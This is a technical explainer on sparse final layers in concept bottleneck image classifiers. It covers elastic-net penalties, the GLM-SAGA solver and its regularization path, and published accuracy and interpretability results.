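# Sparse linear prediction layers on concept scores and their accuracy cost

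## Concept scores, the linear layer on top of them, and what makes it sparse

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "red head" or "metal handle", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They wrote the prediction as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into a prediction. Classifiers built on human-named attributes date back at least to 2009, but networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues rebuilt the idea with modern networks and tested it on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and on telling apart the 200 bird species in the CUB photograph collection, which has 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

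Models that predict a class from concept scores usually do so with a single linear layer. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on these models and found it by far the most popular choice. A linear layer with ten weights is easy to read, but one for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, may use 4,500 concepts and so have 4.5 million weights. Researchers are therefore interested in sparse layers, in which most weights are exactly zero, and in how much accuracy these layers lose.

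### Backbone, concept layer, final layer

Most of these models have three parts. The backbone is an image network that someone trained earlier, for example a ResNet-50, and it turns the image into a vector of features (2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50, none of which has a name). The concept layer turns the features into concept scores. The final layer turns the concept scores into class scores, and the model picks the class with the highest one. In symbols close to those that Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use:

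$$z = \phi(x), \qquad s = W_c\,z, \qquad \text{class scores} = W s + b$$

Here $\phi$ is the backbone, $W_c$ is the concept layer and $s$ is the vector of concept scores. The final layer's weight matrix $W$ has one row per class and one column per concept, and the bias $b$ has one constant per class.

Koh and colleagues used human annotations to teach their model the concepts, which is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to propose the concepts and CLIP, a network that places images and texts in one shared space, to supply the training signal for the concept layer. The backbone and concept layer then stay fixed while the final layer trains, so fitting $W$ is ordinary linear classification.

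Before fitting it, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each concept's score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A score of 2.0 therefore lies two standard deviations above the average image, and a negative score means that the concept is weaker here than usual. The contribution of a concept to a class is its score times its weight for that class. Contributions and bias add up to the class score exactly, with no approximation. For the class "red-headed woodpecker", with three concepts and invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

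| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| a rosy breast | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| a long tail | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.9, to which the model adds the bias. The absence of a rosy breast raises the class score because a negative concept score times a negative weight is positive. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in a real woodpecker photograph, and their charts label such a contribution with "NOT" in front of the concept. The long tail has a weight of exactly zero, so it contributes nothing in this or any other photograph, and anyone inspecting the model can ignore it for this class.

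Errors in a sum this simple are also easy to correct. The model misclassified one ImageNet photograph as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, with a score of 2.70 for the concept "a hat". When Oikarinen and colleagues set that score to zero, the model correctly predicted a strainer.

### Why a dense final layer explains little

With a dense final layer, the same sum has thousands of terms. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one on ImageNet and plotted its explanation for a photograph of a poodle. The ten largest concept contributions accounted for almost none of the class score of 25.29. Nearly all of it came from 4,512 other features, which the plot combined into a single bar. They report that the top five concepts cover only a few percent of a dense model's decision, but often 60 to 70% of a sparse model's. Thousands of small terms are too many to check by eye. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse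 Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) cite research in which people understood explanations best when they had fewer than 32 concepts.

In a dense layer, the thousands of small terms together help determine the class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested this on ImageNet with unnamed backbone features instead of concepts, but the arithmetic is the same. The dense layer reached 74.03% accuracy with all features, 58.46% with only the ten largest weights per class, and 55.22% with only the remaining weights. For a sparse layer on the same features, the corresponding figures were 72.24%, 69.78% and 10.84%.

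Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the layer's features to predict the model's scores. They showed annotators five randomly chosen features that the layer used for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three images the model would score highest for it. Annotators picked correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

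Concept models behave no better. Srivastava and colleagues took three trained on CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights per class. This changed 98% of predictions for LM4CV and 81% for LaBo, both built on CLIP, and 49% for the label-free model, which normally has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Even a layer that is sparse by the usual standards can therefore depend on weights outside the top five.

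One result is less favorable to sparsity. Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanations from the dense and sparse versions of their ImageNet model on 350 images, and sparsity made little difference to which explanation the workers found more reasonable. However, the workers saw only the names of five concepts, not how much of the score those concepts accounted for, and the two versions often have similar top fives. The experiment therefore measured whether the leading concepts look sensible, and could hardly have detected that they contribute little to the score in the dense model.

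### Penalties, and why L1 gives exact zeros

To obtain zeros, one minimizes the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the weights, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Four penalties matter:

$$\|W\|_0 = \text{number of nonzero } W_{ij}, \qquad \|W\|_1 = \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|, \qquad \|W\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2$$

$$R_\alpha(W) = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|W\|_1$$

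The last is the elastic net, a mixture of the L1 and L2 penalties. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the lasso, which uses only the L1 penalty, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ridge regression, which uses only the L2 penalty.

Ideally, one would limit the L0 count directly. Minimizing it exactly means searching through subsets of concepts, and for a single class there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 concepts out of 200. The L1 penalty also produces zeros, and because it is convex, a solver can find the best solution without such a search.

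A problem with one weight shows why. Let $a$ be the weight that would fit the data best if there were no penalty, and suppose that moving from $a$ to $w$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ in fit. Adding $\lambda|w|$ and minimizing gives

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0),$$

while adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ gives $w = a/(1+\lambda)$. A charge of $\lambda$ for any nonzero weight, which is the L0 penalty, leaves $w = a$ when $|a| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ and sets it to zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.3$:

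| Unpenalized weight | L0 | L1 | L2 | Elastic net, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

L1 and L2 penalties differ in their slopes near zero. L1 adds $\lambda$ to the loss per unit of weight, however small the weight. If moving a weight away from zero improves the fit by less than that, the weight stays at exactly zero. The slope of L2 is $\lambda w$, which vanishes as $w$ approaches zero, so if moving away from zero improves the fit at all, some small nonzero weight lowers the total loss. L2 therefore shrinks a layer's weights but leaves nearly all of them nonzero.

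L1 also subtracts 0.3 from the weights it keeps, as its column shows, and this changes their ratios. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.5 and 0.1, so their ratio goes from 2:1 to 5:1. An L1 layer can therefore lose accuracy both by dropping concepts and by distorting the balance among those that remain. Refitting the remaining weights without the penalty undoes the distortion and keeps the zeros.

The small L2 part of the elastic net mainly adds stability. When two concepts have almost identical scores (such as "a beak" and "a pointed beak"), L1 alone barely distinguishes between them, and small changes in the data can switch which one gets the weight. The L2 term favours sharing the weight between them. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, as do De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Both groups fit the layer with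 GLM-SAGA, the solver that Wong and colleagues wrote for this purpose. Standardizing the scores also matters, because a concept whose raw scores were ten times larger would need only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution, and would incur only a tenth of the L1 penalty.

### Three properties that share the name

Researchers use "sparse" for three different properties of a concept bottleneck model, and a model can have one without the others.

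Per-class sparsity means that each row of $W$ has few nonzero weights, so each class depends on few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues made the average number of nonzero weights per class a metric for comparing models. The label-free ImageNet model is sparse in this sense, with 34,550 of its 4.5 million weights nonzero, or about 35 per class.

Whole-model sparsity means that the model uses few concepts across all classes, so most columns of $W$ contain only zeros. Having few nonzero weights in each row does not guarantee this. The ImageNet model's 34,550 nonzero weights would be enough to connect each of its roughly 4,500 concepts to seven or eight classes, so somebody auditing the model might have to understand thousands of concepts. The elastic net penalizes each weight separately and has no particular tendency to empty a column, so some methods use group penalties that remove whole concepts.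 *AnyBottle* (2026) also aims for a small set of concepts, but it builds the bottleneck incrementally and keeps only the concepts needed to account for a teacher model's behaviour.

Per-image sparsity means that few concepts contribute much to any one decision, though $W$ may be dense. De Santis and colleagues argue that this is the property to control. A pineapple may be growing in a field or lie peeled on a plate, and both images belong to the same ImageNet class, so the class may need many concepts while each photograph needs only a few. A limit per class is most restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and an average of five weights each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. Some methods pursue per-image sparsity with a selector that chooses concepts separately for each input. Knab and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether sparse concept scores or sparse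 weights work better, because systematic comparisons are scarce.

All three properties concern how a classifier gets from concepts to classes. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, works at an earlier step, before any classes are involved. It rewrites an image's CLIP embedding as a sparse, nonnegative combination of concepts from a vocabulary of 15,000.

### Two losses that reports often mix

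A sparse concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary network for two reasons. Replacing the backbone's features with concept scores discards whatever the concepts fail to capture, and the resulting drop in accuracy is the bottleneck loss. Replacing a dense final layer with a sparse one on the same scores lowers accuracy further, and only this second drop is the accuracy cost of sparsity.

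Koh and colleagues measured the bottleneck loss alone, since they imposed no sparsity. On CUB their standard network misclassified 17.5% of the birds. A model that learned the concepts first and the final layer afterwards misclassified 24.3%, and one that learned both together 19.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues published the figures that allow both losses to be worked out on five datasets, with 25 to 35 weights per class in the sparse version:

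| Dataset | Standard network | Concept scores, dense | Concept scores, sparse | Bottleneck loss | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 87.50% | 86.40% | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 67.93% | 65.13% | 2.17 | 2.80 |
| CUB | 76.70% | 74.25% | 74.31% | 2.45 | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 48.25% | 43.68% | 0.31 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.09% | 71.95% | 2.04 | 2.14 |

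On ImageNet, sparsity accounts for almost half of the total gap of 4.18 points. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, it accounts for nearly all of the gap. On CUB it accounts for none, because the dense layer overfits the roughly 5,900 training images of 200 species, and the sparsity penalty reduces overfitting enough to offset the accuracy lost by removing weights. The accuracy loss also depends on the layer's inputs. On Places365, a sparse layer fitted directly to the backbone's features loses about ten points, falling to 38.46%, while one fitted to concept scores loses fewer than five.

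Both losses are hard to interpret because of leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, $\hat C_i$ is the predicted score, $C_i$ is the true concept and $Y$ is the class label. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

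A dense layer can combine such hints from thousands of scores, and Srivastava and colleagues proved that, with enough concepts, even an untrained, random concept layer need not reduce accuracy. A small drop in accuracy from the bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the concepts suffice for the task. Some of the accuracy that a sparse layer gives up may have come from these hints rather than from the named concepts.

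## GLM-SAGA: fitting sparse final layers at every penalty strength

To use the elastic net, we still have to choose λ. A larger λ gives a sparser final layer, but we can't tell in advance how many weights a given λ will leave or how accurate the model will be. The usual solution is to fit the layer at many values of λ, from strong to weak, and pick one model from the resulting series, called the regularization path. The standard program for this is glmnet, described in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010). It uses coordinate descent, which finds the best value for one weight while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next weight, and cycles until the weights stop changing.

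*ParaDeAl* (2026), which compares newer solvers with glmnet, describes the shortcuts that make this fast. One rule discards most features before a fit starts and checks them again afterwards, and the solver cycles mainly through weights that are already nonzero. However, each update depends on the one before it, so a GPU, which gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, helps little. Wong and colleagues found that such solvers struggled with deep-network features even at a single value of λ, and they wrote GLM-SAGA to compute the whole path on a GPU. They used it on unnamed backbone features, and the label-free concept bottleneck model, with its 25 to 35 weights per class, applies it to concept scores.

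### One update of the layer

GLM-SAGA takes the path from glmnet and replaces coordinate descent with a minibatch version of SAGA, an optimization method that Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, introduced. The inputs must have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all weights start at zero. Write $s_i$ for the concept scores of training image $i$, and $y_i$ for a vector with a 1 at the image's true class and 0 elsewhere. One update then has five steps:

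1. Draw a minibatch $B$ of images and compute their class probabilities $p_i$ with the current weights. The residual of an image is $r_i = p_i - y_i$.
2. Compute the minibatch gradient $G = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} r_i s_i^\top$. Compute $G'$ in the same way from the residuals that the solver stored when it last used these images.
3. Move the weights to $V = W - \gamma\,(G - G' + \bar G)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\bar G$ is the average stored gradient over all $n$ training images.
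4. Apply the proximal step to $V$, which shrinks all weights and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The result is the new $W$.
5. Store the new residuals in place of the old ones, and add $\frac{|B|}{n}(G - G')$ to $\bar G$.

GLM-SAGA updates the biases in the same way but skips the proximal step, because the penalty does not apply to them. Wong and colleagues write out the algorithm for linear regression, where the residual is the prediction minus the target. For classification, only the residual changes.

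Suppose the layer gives an image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and the second class is correct. The residuals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. For a concept with a score of 2.0 in this image, the gradients for the three weights are 1.4, −1.6 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, an update from this image alone would raise the concept's weight for the correct class by 0.16 and lower its weight for the first class by 0.14.

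The stored gradients in step 3 reduce the noise from sampling minibatches. At the best solution, the average gradient of the loss balances the penalty, but the gradients of individual images still differ, so steps on random minibatches keep moving the weights. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent reduces this movement by shrinking the step size towards zero, which slows convergence. SAGA instead subtracts the stored gradient of the same images, $G'$, and adds the stored average over all images, $\bar G$. Averaged over random minibatches, $G'$ equals $\bar G$, so the correction does not bias the step. As the weights settle, the stored residuals approach the current ones, $G - G'$ approaches zero, and each step approaches one computed on the full training set.

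The step size can therefore stay constant. This especially helps when fitting a sparse layer, because leftover noise would keep pushing small weights back and forth across the threshold for zero, and the number of nonzero weights would never settle.

### One stored number per image and class

SAGA stores a gradient for every training image, and each gradient, stored in full, is as large as the layer. With a million images, 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the stored gradients would contain about 2 trillion numbers and take up 8 terabytes at four bytes each.

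With a linear layer, the solver does not need to store full gradients. The gradient for image $i$ is $r_i s_i^\top$, and the scores $s_i$ do not change during the fit, so the solver can store only the residuals $r_i$ and multiply them by the scores to recover the gradient. This takes one number per image and class, which is a billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes, in the same example. Defazio and colleagues had pointed out that one number fewer per image is enough. The probabilities sum to one, so each image's residuals sum to zero and the last can be calculated from the others. The size of the table does not depend on the number of concepts, which suits models with thousands of them.

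The shortcut works only for the classification loss. If the L2 penalty were part of each image's loss, the stored gradient would be $r_i s_i^\top + \lambda(1-\alpha)W$, where $W$ is the weights from when the solver last used that image. Those old weights can't be recovered from the residual, so the table can't include the L2 term. Wong and colleagues move it into the proximal step, which has to handle the L1 term anyway. Defazio and colleagues had described another solution, subtracting the exact gradient of the L2 term at every update.

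GLM-SAGA loses a convergence guarantee by moving the L2 term into the proximal step. Gazagnadou, Gower and Salmon analysed the minibatch method that Wong and colleagues adapted in *Optimal Mini-Batch and Step Sizes for SAGA* (2019). They proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step if the smooth part of the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\mu$ in every direction. The L2 term ensures this in their analysis, which has no proximal step. Without that term, the smooth part is only the loss, which may be flat in some directions. For example, if two concepts have identical scores, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the loss.

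Losing the guarantee probably matters little in practice. At α = 0.99 the L2 coefficient is only 0.01λ, and it falls a thousandfold along the path. The bound Gazagnadou and colleagues proved on the number of steps grows roughly as $1/\mu$, so it would not guarantee fast convergence with such a weak L2 term anyway. For the original method, which uses one image at a time and does allow a proximal step, Defazio and colleagues proved a slower rate without assuming strong convexity, with the error of the averaged weights falling in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. Wong and colleagues rely on the fast convergence they observed. The released package also includes tests that compare its solutions with those of solvers in the Python library scikit-learn.

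### The proximal step

For a penalty $h$, the proximal step replaces a value $v$ with the weight that best trades off the penalty against staying close to $v$:

$$\operatorname{prox}(v) = \arg\min_w \left\{ h(w) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}(w - v)^2 \right\}$$

With the elastic net as $h$, each weight has its own small problem with an exact answer. Write $\lambda_1 = \gamma\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2 = \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$. Then

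$$\operatorname{prox}(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{v-\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } v > \lambda_1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{v+\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } v < -\lambda_1 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The subtraction comes from the L1 penalty and the division from the L2 penalty. Wong and colleagues misprint the second condition as $\beta < \lambda_1$ in their own notation, omitting the minus sign. Code that copies this condition would lose the sparsity.

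Take a step size of 0.1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.99, so that $\lambda_1 = 0.0495$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0005$:

| Weight after the gradient step | Correct result | Result with the misprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.089 |
| −0.30 | −0.250 | −0.250 |

The misprint changes only the values that should become zero.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again in a later update. The gradient step moves it by $\gamma$ times the size of its gradient, and the proximal step sets it back to zero unless that distance exceeds $\gamma\lambda\alpha$. The step size $\gamma$ cancels from this comparison, so near the solution a weight stays at zero if the size of its gradient is at most $\lambda\alpha$.

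### The path from λ_max down

The same condition tells the solver where to start. Above some value of λ no weight can leave zero, and the layer predicts from its biases alone. Wong and colleagues give this value for regression, with one target per image. For a classifier, with $j$ running over the concepts and $c$ over the classes, it becomes

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_{j,\,c}\,\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{ij}\,y_{ic}\right|$$

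With standardized scores, the sum simplifies. For each concept and class, one multiplies the share of training images that belong to the class by the concept's mean score in that class. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of these products, divided by α. With ten equally common classes, α = 0.99, and a strongest concept whose mean score is 2.0 in its class, $\lambda_{\max} = 0.1 \times 2.0 / 0.99 \approx 0.202$. When α = 0, the formula divides by zero and there is no $\lambda_{\max}$, because a pure L2 penalty never sets all the weights to zero, however strong it is.

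The solver works through 100 penalty values from $\lambda_{\max}$ down to $0.001\,\lambda_{\max}$, evenly spaced on a log scale, so each value is about 7% smaller than the one before. In the example, the penalty falls from 0.202 to 0.0002, and the layer goes from having no nonzero weights to having nearly all of its weights nonzero.

Each fit starts from the weights of the previous one. Neighbouring solutions are close together, so each fit needs few updates with this warm start. The path runs downwards from $\lambda_{\max}$ because the solution there needs no fitting beyond the biases. R-universe's *A History of glmnet* traces the combination of coordinate descent and warm starts to work by Friedman and others in 2007. GLM-SAGA keeps the warm starts but uses a different solver.

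Wong and colleagues suggest that features whose weights become nonzero early are more useful for accuracy. In the ImageNet and Places-10 classes they plotted, these features also seemed to match the object better than later ones. Places-10 is a set of ten scene types from Places365, such as "volcano" and "laundromat".

At each λ, the simpler of two stopping rules ends the fit once an update changes the weights and biases by no more than 0.0001, measured as the length of the combined change. Wong and colleagues found this enough for most problems, because the number of nonzero weights no longer changed. On ImageNet, single minibatches vary too much for this rule, so they stop when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for five passes over the data. The choice of rule matters more here than in ordinary training because a fit that ends too early can have about the right accuracy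 but the wrong number of nonzero weights.

The solver can need some tuning. Wong and colleagues present it as working with a fixed step size, but the released package's documentation page, PyPI's *glm saga*, also lists an option that reduces the step size from its starting value. The page recommends a stronger reduction if the solution path is unstable and a weaker one if progress stalls. By default, the package ends the path with an extra fit at λ = 0, which produces a dense layer from the same solver and inputs. This layer is the baseline needed to measure how much accuracy the sparse layers lose.

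The user still has to choose one of the hundred models. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation and chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best on the path. They call the 5% threshold illustrative. A user who wants to limit the number of weights instead can choose the most accurate layer within that limit.

### Run times

Wong and colleagues timed both solvers on CIFAR-10, using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Each run covered a path of 100 penalty strengths at α = 0.99. GLM-SAGA used minibatches of 512 images and a step size of 0.1.

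| Training images | glmnet (minutes) | GLM-SAGA (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

glmnet is the better choice for a couple of thousand images. At 50,000 it needs nearly 13 hours, more than 23 times as long as GLM-SAGA. The comparison mixes algorithm and hardware, since glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card. Faster hardware alone does not explain how the times grow, though: from 5,000 to 50,000 images glmnet's time rose thirteenfold and GLM-SAGA's by half. The graphics card was also only 10 to 20% busy, so part of the small rise reflects spare capacity.

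GLM-SAGA took about 6 hours to fit the full ImageNet path on a million images, or less than 4 minutes per model. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary optimizer took about 4 hours on the CIFAR-10 problem for a single value of λ. Standard optimizers handle the L1 penalty's corner at zero badly and have to lower their step size gradually to converge.

### Accuracy on unnamed backbone features

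On ImageNet, the selected layer used about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class and lost less than two points of accuracy. The table adds the other image models that Wong and colleagues tested. "Robust" backbones were trained on images altered slightly to fool them, which tends to make their features easier for people to recognize. The last two columns show accuracy when each class uses only its ten largest weights.

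| Data and backbone | Dense | Sparse | Accuracy cost | Dense, top 10 | Sparse, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 72.24% | 1.79 | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, wide | 77.07% | 73.48% | 3.59 | 72.42% | 73.45% |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23% | 59.99% | 1.24 | 28.99% | 45.82% |
| Places-10, standard | 83.30% | 77.40% | 5.90 | 83.60% | 77.40% |
| Places-10, robust | 80.20% | 77.80% | 2.40 | 76.10% | 76.60% |

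These accuracy losses depend partly on the selection rule, so each is best read as one point on a curve of accuracy against sparsity. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose loss on the validation images was within a 5-point tolerance, so the loss on test images can be above or below 5 points. A stricter tolerance would have given smaller losses and more nonzero weights.

On Places-10 with the standard backbone, simple truncation beat the elastic net at a similar number of weights. Keeping only the dense layer's ten largest weights per class did not reduce its accuracy, and the truncated layer was 6.2 points more accurate than the sparse layer. The sparse layer seems to have used ten or fewer features per class, since its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, once those ten were removed.

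However, the top ten weights did not faithfully explain the dense layer's predictions. Without them, the layer still reached 81.20% accuracy, so the remaining features carried nearly the same information. Someone who read only the top ten would see features that were good enough to predict the class but that the dense layer hardly needed.

Wong and colleagues also fitted sparse layers on BERT, a language model, to classify comments as toxic, insulting and so on. Across twelve such tasks, balanced so that guessing gives 50%, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 8.5. In three of the twelve, using only the sparse layer's five largest weights did no better than guessing. A sparse layer's decision usually depends mostly on a few weights, but the penalty does not guarantee this.

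### What people could do with the sparse layers

Annotators saw five of a layer's features and guessed which of three images the model scored highest for a class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where chance is 33%. They saw the features as synthetic images that strongly activate them, along with their weights. The model had scored the three candidate images fairly high, very high and extremely high for the class. Each layer was tested on 1,000 tasks over 100 ImageNet classes, with up to five annotators per task.

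Wong and colleagues split the results by whether the image with the highest score belonged to the class, which is useful because annotators could have done well by spotting the odd object out instead of following the model. When the image did belong to the class, annotators found it 72.22% of the time with the sparse layer and 44.02% with the dense one. When it didn't, the figures were 57.33% and 30.64%, so the sparse layer's advantage also holds where the model's preference differs from the label.

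The choice of model limits this result. The backbone was the robust ResNet-50, whose features are unusually easy to visualize, and the sparse layer was fairly inaccurate, with 57.65% accuracy and an average of 39 features per class. Five features drawn from about 39 also naturally reveal more of a decision than five from a dense layer, even though the study drew only features with at least 5% of the largest weight. The study therefore shows that a handful of features is a fair sample of a sparse layer, but not that the features themselves are easier to understand.

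The debugging experiments are closer to what a user would do. For each misclassified image, Wong and colleagues compared every feature's contribution to the wrong class with its contribution to the right one, and set the feature with the largest difference to zero. With the sparse layer on the robust backbone, this change corrected 26% of the errors (5,673 images). Annotators who saw some of these images without labels judged that the responsible feature matched the image 70.70% of the time, compared with 16.63% for a random feature, so most of these errors came from a pattern that people could see.

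A test on toxic comments checked whether findings about a sparse layer also apply to the dense model it replaces. Developers had retrained a BERT classifier so that it would not treat mentions of religions or nationalities as signs of toxicity. Its sparse layer showed that the classifier now treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences that the sparse model had correctly flagged changed its prediction to "non-toxic" for 74.4% of them. With the original dense layer, the same additions led to a "non-toxic" prediction in 62.2% of cases. The dense model therefore had the same fault, but to a lesser degree than the sparse layer suggested.

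### Shrinkage and correlated concepts

Shrinkage is one of two weaknesses that come from the penalty and would remain even with a perfect solver. It is strongest at the sparse end of the path, where λ is high. Refitting the chosen weights without a penalty removes the shrinkage and keeps the other weights at zero.

glmnet has such a remedy. *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* (2021) describes a simplified relaxed lasso, available from version 4.1, which blends the penalized weights with an unpenalized refit of the same features. GLM-SAGA's unpenalized fit at the end of the path is no substitute, because it uses all features and not just the selected ones. Another approach is to change the penalty. *NIMO* (2025), a linear model whose inputs a neural network adjusts, uses a "sub-L1" penalty that shrinks large weights less than L1 does. Such penalties are no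 longer convex, so a solver can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one.

Correlated concepts cause a different problem. The L2 term has only a weak effect at α = 0.99, although, as Wong and colleagues note, it should make these concepts share weight and so enter the path together. Suppose two concepts have identical scores and together need a weight of 0.8, with λ = 0.5. The L1 part of the penalty is 0.396 however the weight is divided. The L2 part is 0.0016 if one concept has all the weight and 0.0008 if the weight is split equally. That difference of 0.0008 is enough to produce an equal split when the scores are identical, but if one concept predicts the class even slightly better, that advantage can easily outweigh it.

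Both outcomes have drawbacks for a reader. If two near-duplicate concepts share the weight, they use up two of the few nonzero weights that a class has. If one gets all the weight, the other disappears from the explanation although it describes the images almost as well. A zero weight therefore means that a concept adds too little to the concepts already in the layer to justify the penalty, though it may still be relevant to the class.

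### Five concepts and fewer

GLM-SAGA works well at 20 to 40 weights per class, but less well at the very short lists that people can take in at a glance. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report this most clearly in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which uses GLM-SAGA to describe single neurons of an image network as weighted sums of concepts. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The regression has the same form as a final layer, with a neuron's activation in place of a class score. They set α to 0.99 and found it "hard/unstable" to reach about five concepts per neuron with this method alone.

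They do not explain the instability, but the path suggests a reason. The user sets λ, and the number of nonzero weights changes in jumps as λ varies. One or two weights more or fewer make little difference when the target is 30, but when it is five, a small change in λ or a slightly unfinished fit can change the explanation a lot. A final layer also uses one λ for all classes, so an average of five weights per class may hide some classes with a dozen and others with none.

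Oikarinen and Weng added a greedy search as a second step, which uses the GLM-SAGA weights only to rank concepts. The search takes the ten concepts with the largest weights among those not yet chosen or rejected, tries adding each one separately to those already chosen, and refits the small model without a penalty each time. It keeps the concept that most improves the correlation with the neuron's real activations on validation images. The search ends at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate improves the correlation by at least 0.02.

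They also tested a simpler second step, which keeps the largest weights from GLM-SAGA and refits them once. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations for neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50, with the average number of concepts in brackets. The concept scores came from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

| Second step | Scores from labels | Scores from SigLIP |
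|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.292 (4.37) | 0.377 (4.68) |
| Top 5 weights, refitted | 0.314 (5) | 0.377 (5) |
| Top 4 weights, refitted | 0.296 (4) | 0.355 (4) |

The simple method did about as well, and with label scores it did better. Oikarinen and Weng still preferred the search because it gives complicated neurons longer descriptions and simple neurons shorter ones. For final layers, the more useful finding is that GLM-SAGA's ranking was already good enough, but it needed a way to set the count and a refit to undo the shrinkage. The comparison has no row for GLM-SAGA with λ alone, so we can't tell how much accuracy the unstable solutions would have lost.

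Among later concept models, VLG-CBM prunes the smallest weights until the layer averages five weights per class, so that models can be compared at equal sparsity. SLDD-Model and QPM retrain the backbone's features to suit a layer with so few weights.

A more direct approach is to drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of nonzero weights to some $k$. Such solvers give each weight an on/off variable and allow at most $k$ to be on. They split the problem into branches by fixing some of these variables, and in each branch they solve an easier version in which the rest may take values between 0 and 1. If this easier version fits worse than a solution already found, the solver can discard the branch. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) brings this search to the GPU, and *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal $k$-sparse GLMs* (2026) speeds up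 the calculation within each branch. Unlike the elastic net, the search can prove that no other set of $k$ weights fits better, but the number of branches can grow very quickly with the number of weights, and a final layer may have millions. GLM-SAGA remains in use for concept models. De Santis and colleagues used it in 2026 and tuned λ until the layer was as sparse as they wanted.

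## Label-free concept bottleneck models: 25 to 35 weights per class

Wong and colleagues released GLM-SAGA in 2021, and Oikarinen and colleagues used it in 2023 to fit the final layer of their label-free model. To their knowledge, it was the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

GPT-3 lists concepts for each class. Five filters then remove concepts that are too long, too close to a class name, too close to another concept, hard for CLIP to find in the training images, or hard to predict from the backbone's features. The concept layer is a single matrix, trained so that each concept's scores across the training images correlate with CLIP's ratings of how well the concept's name fits each image.

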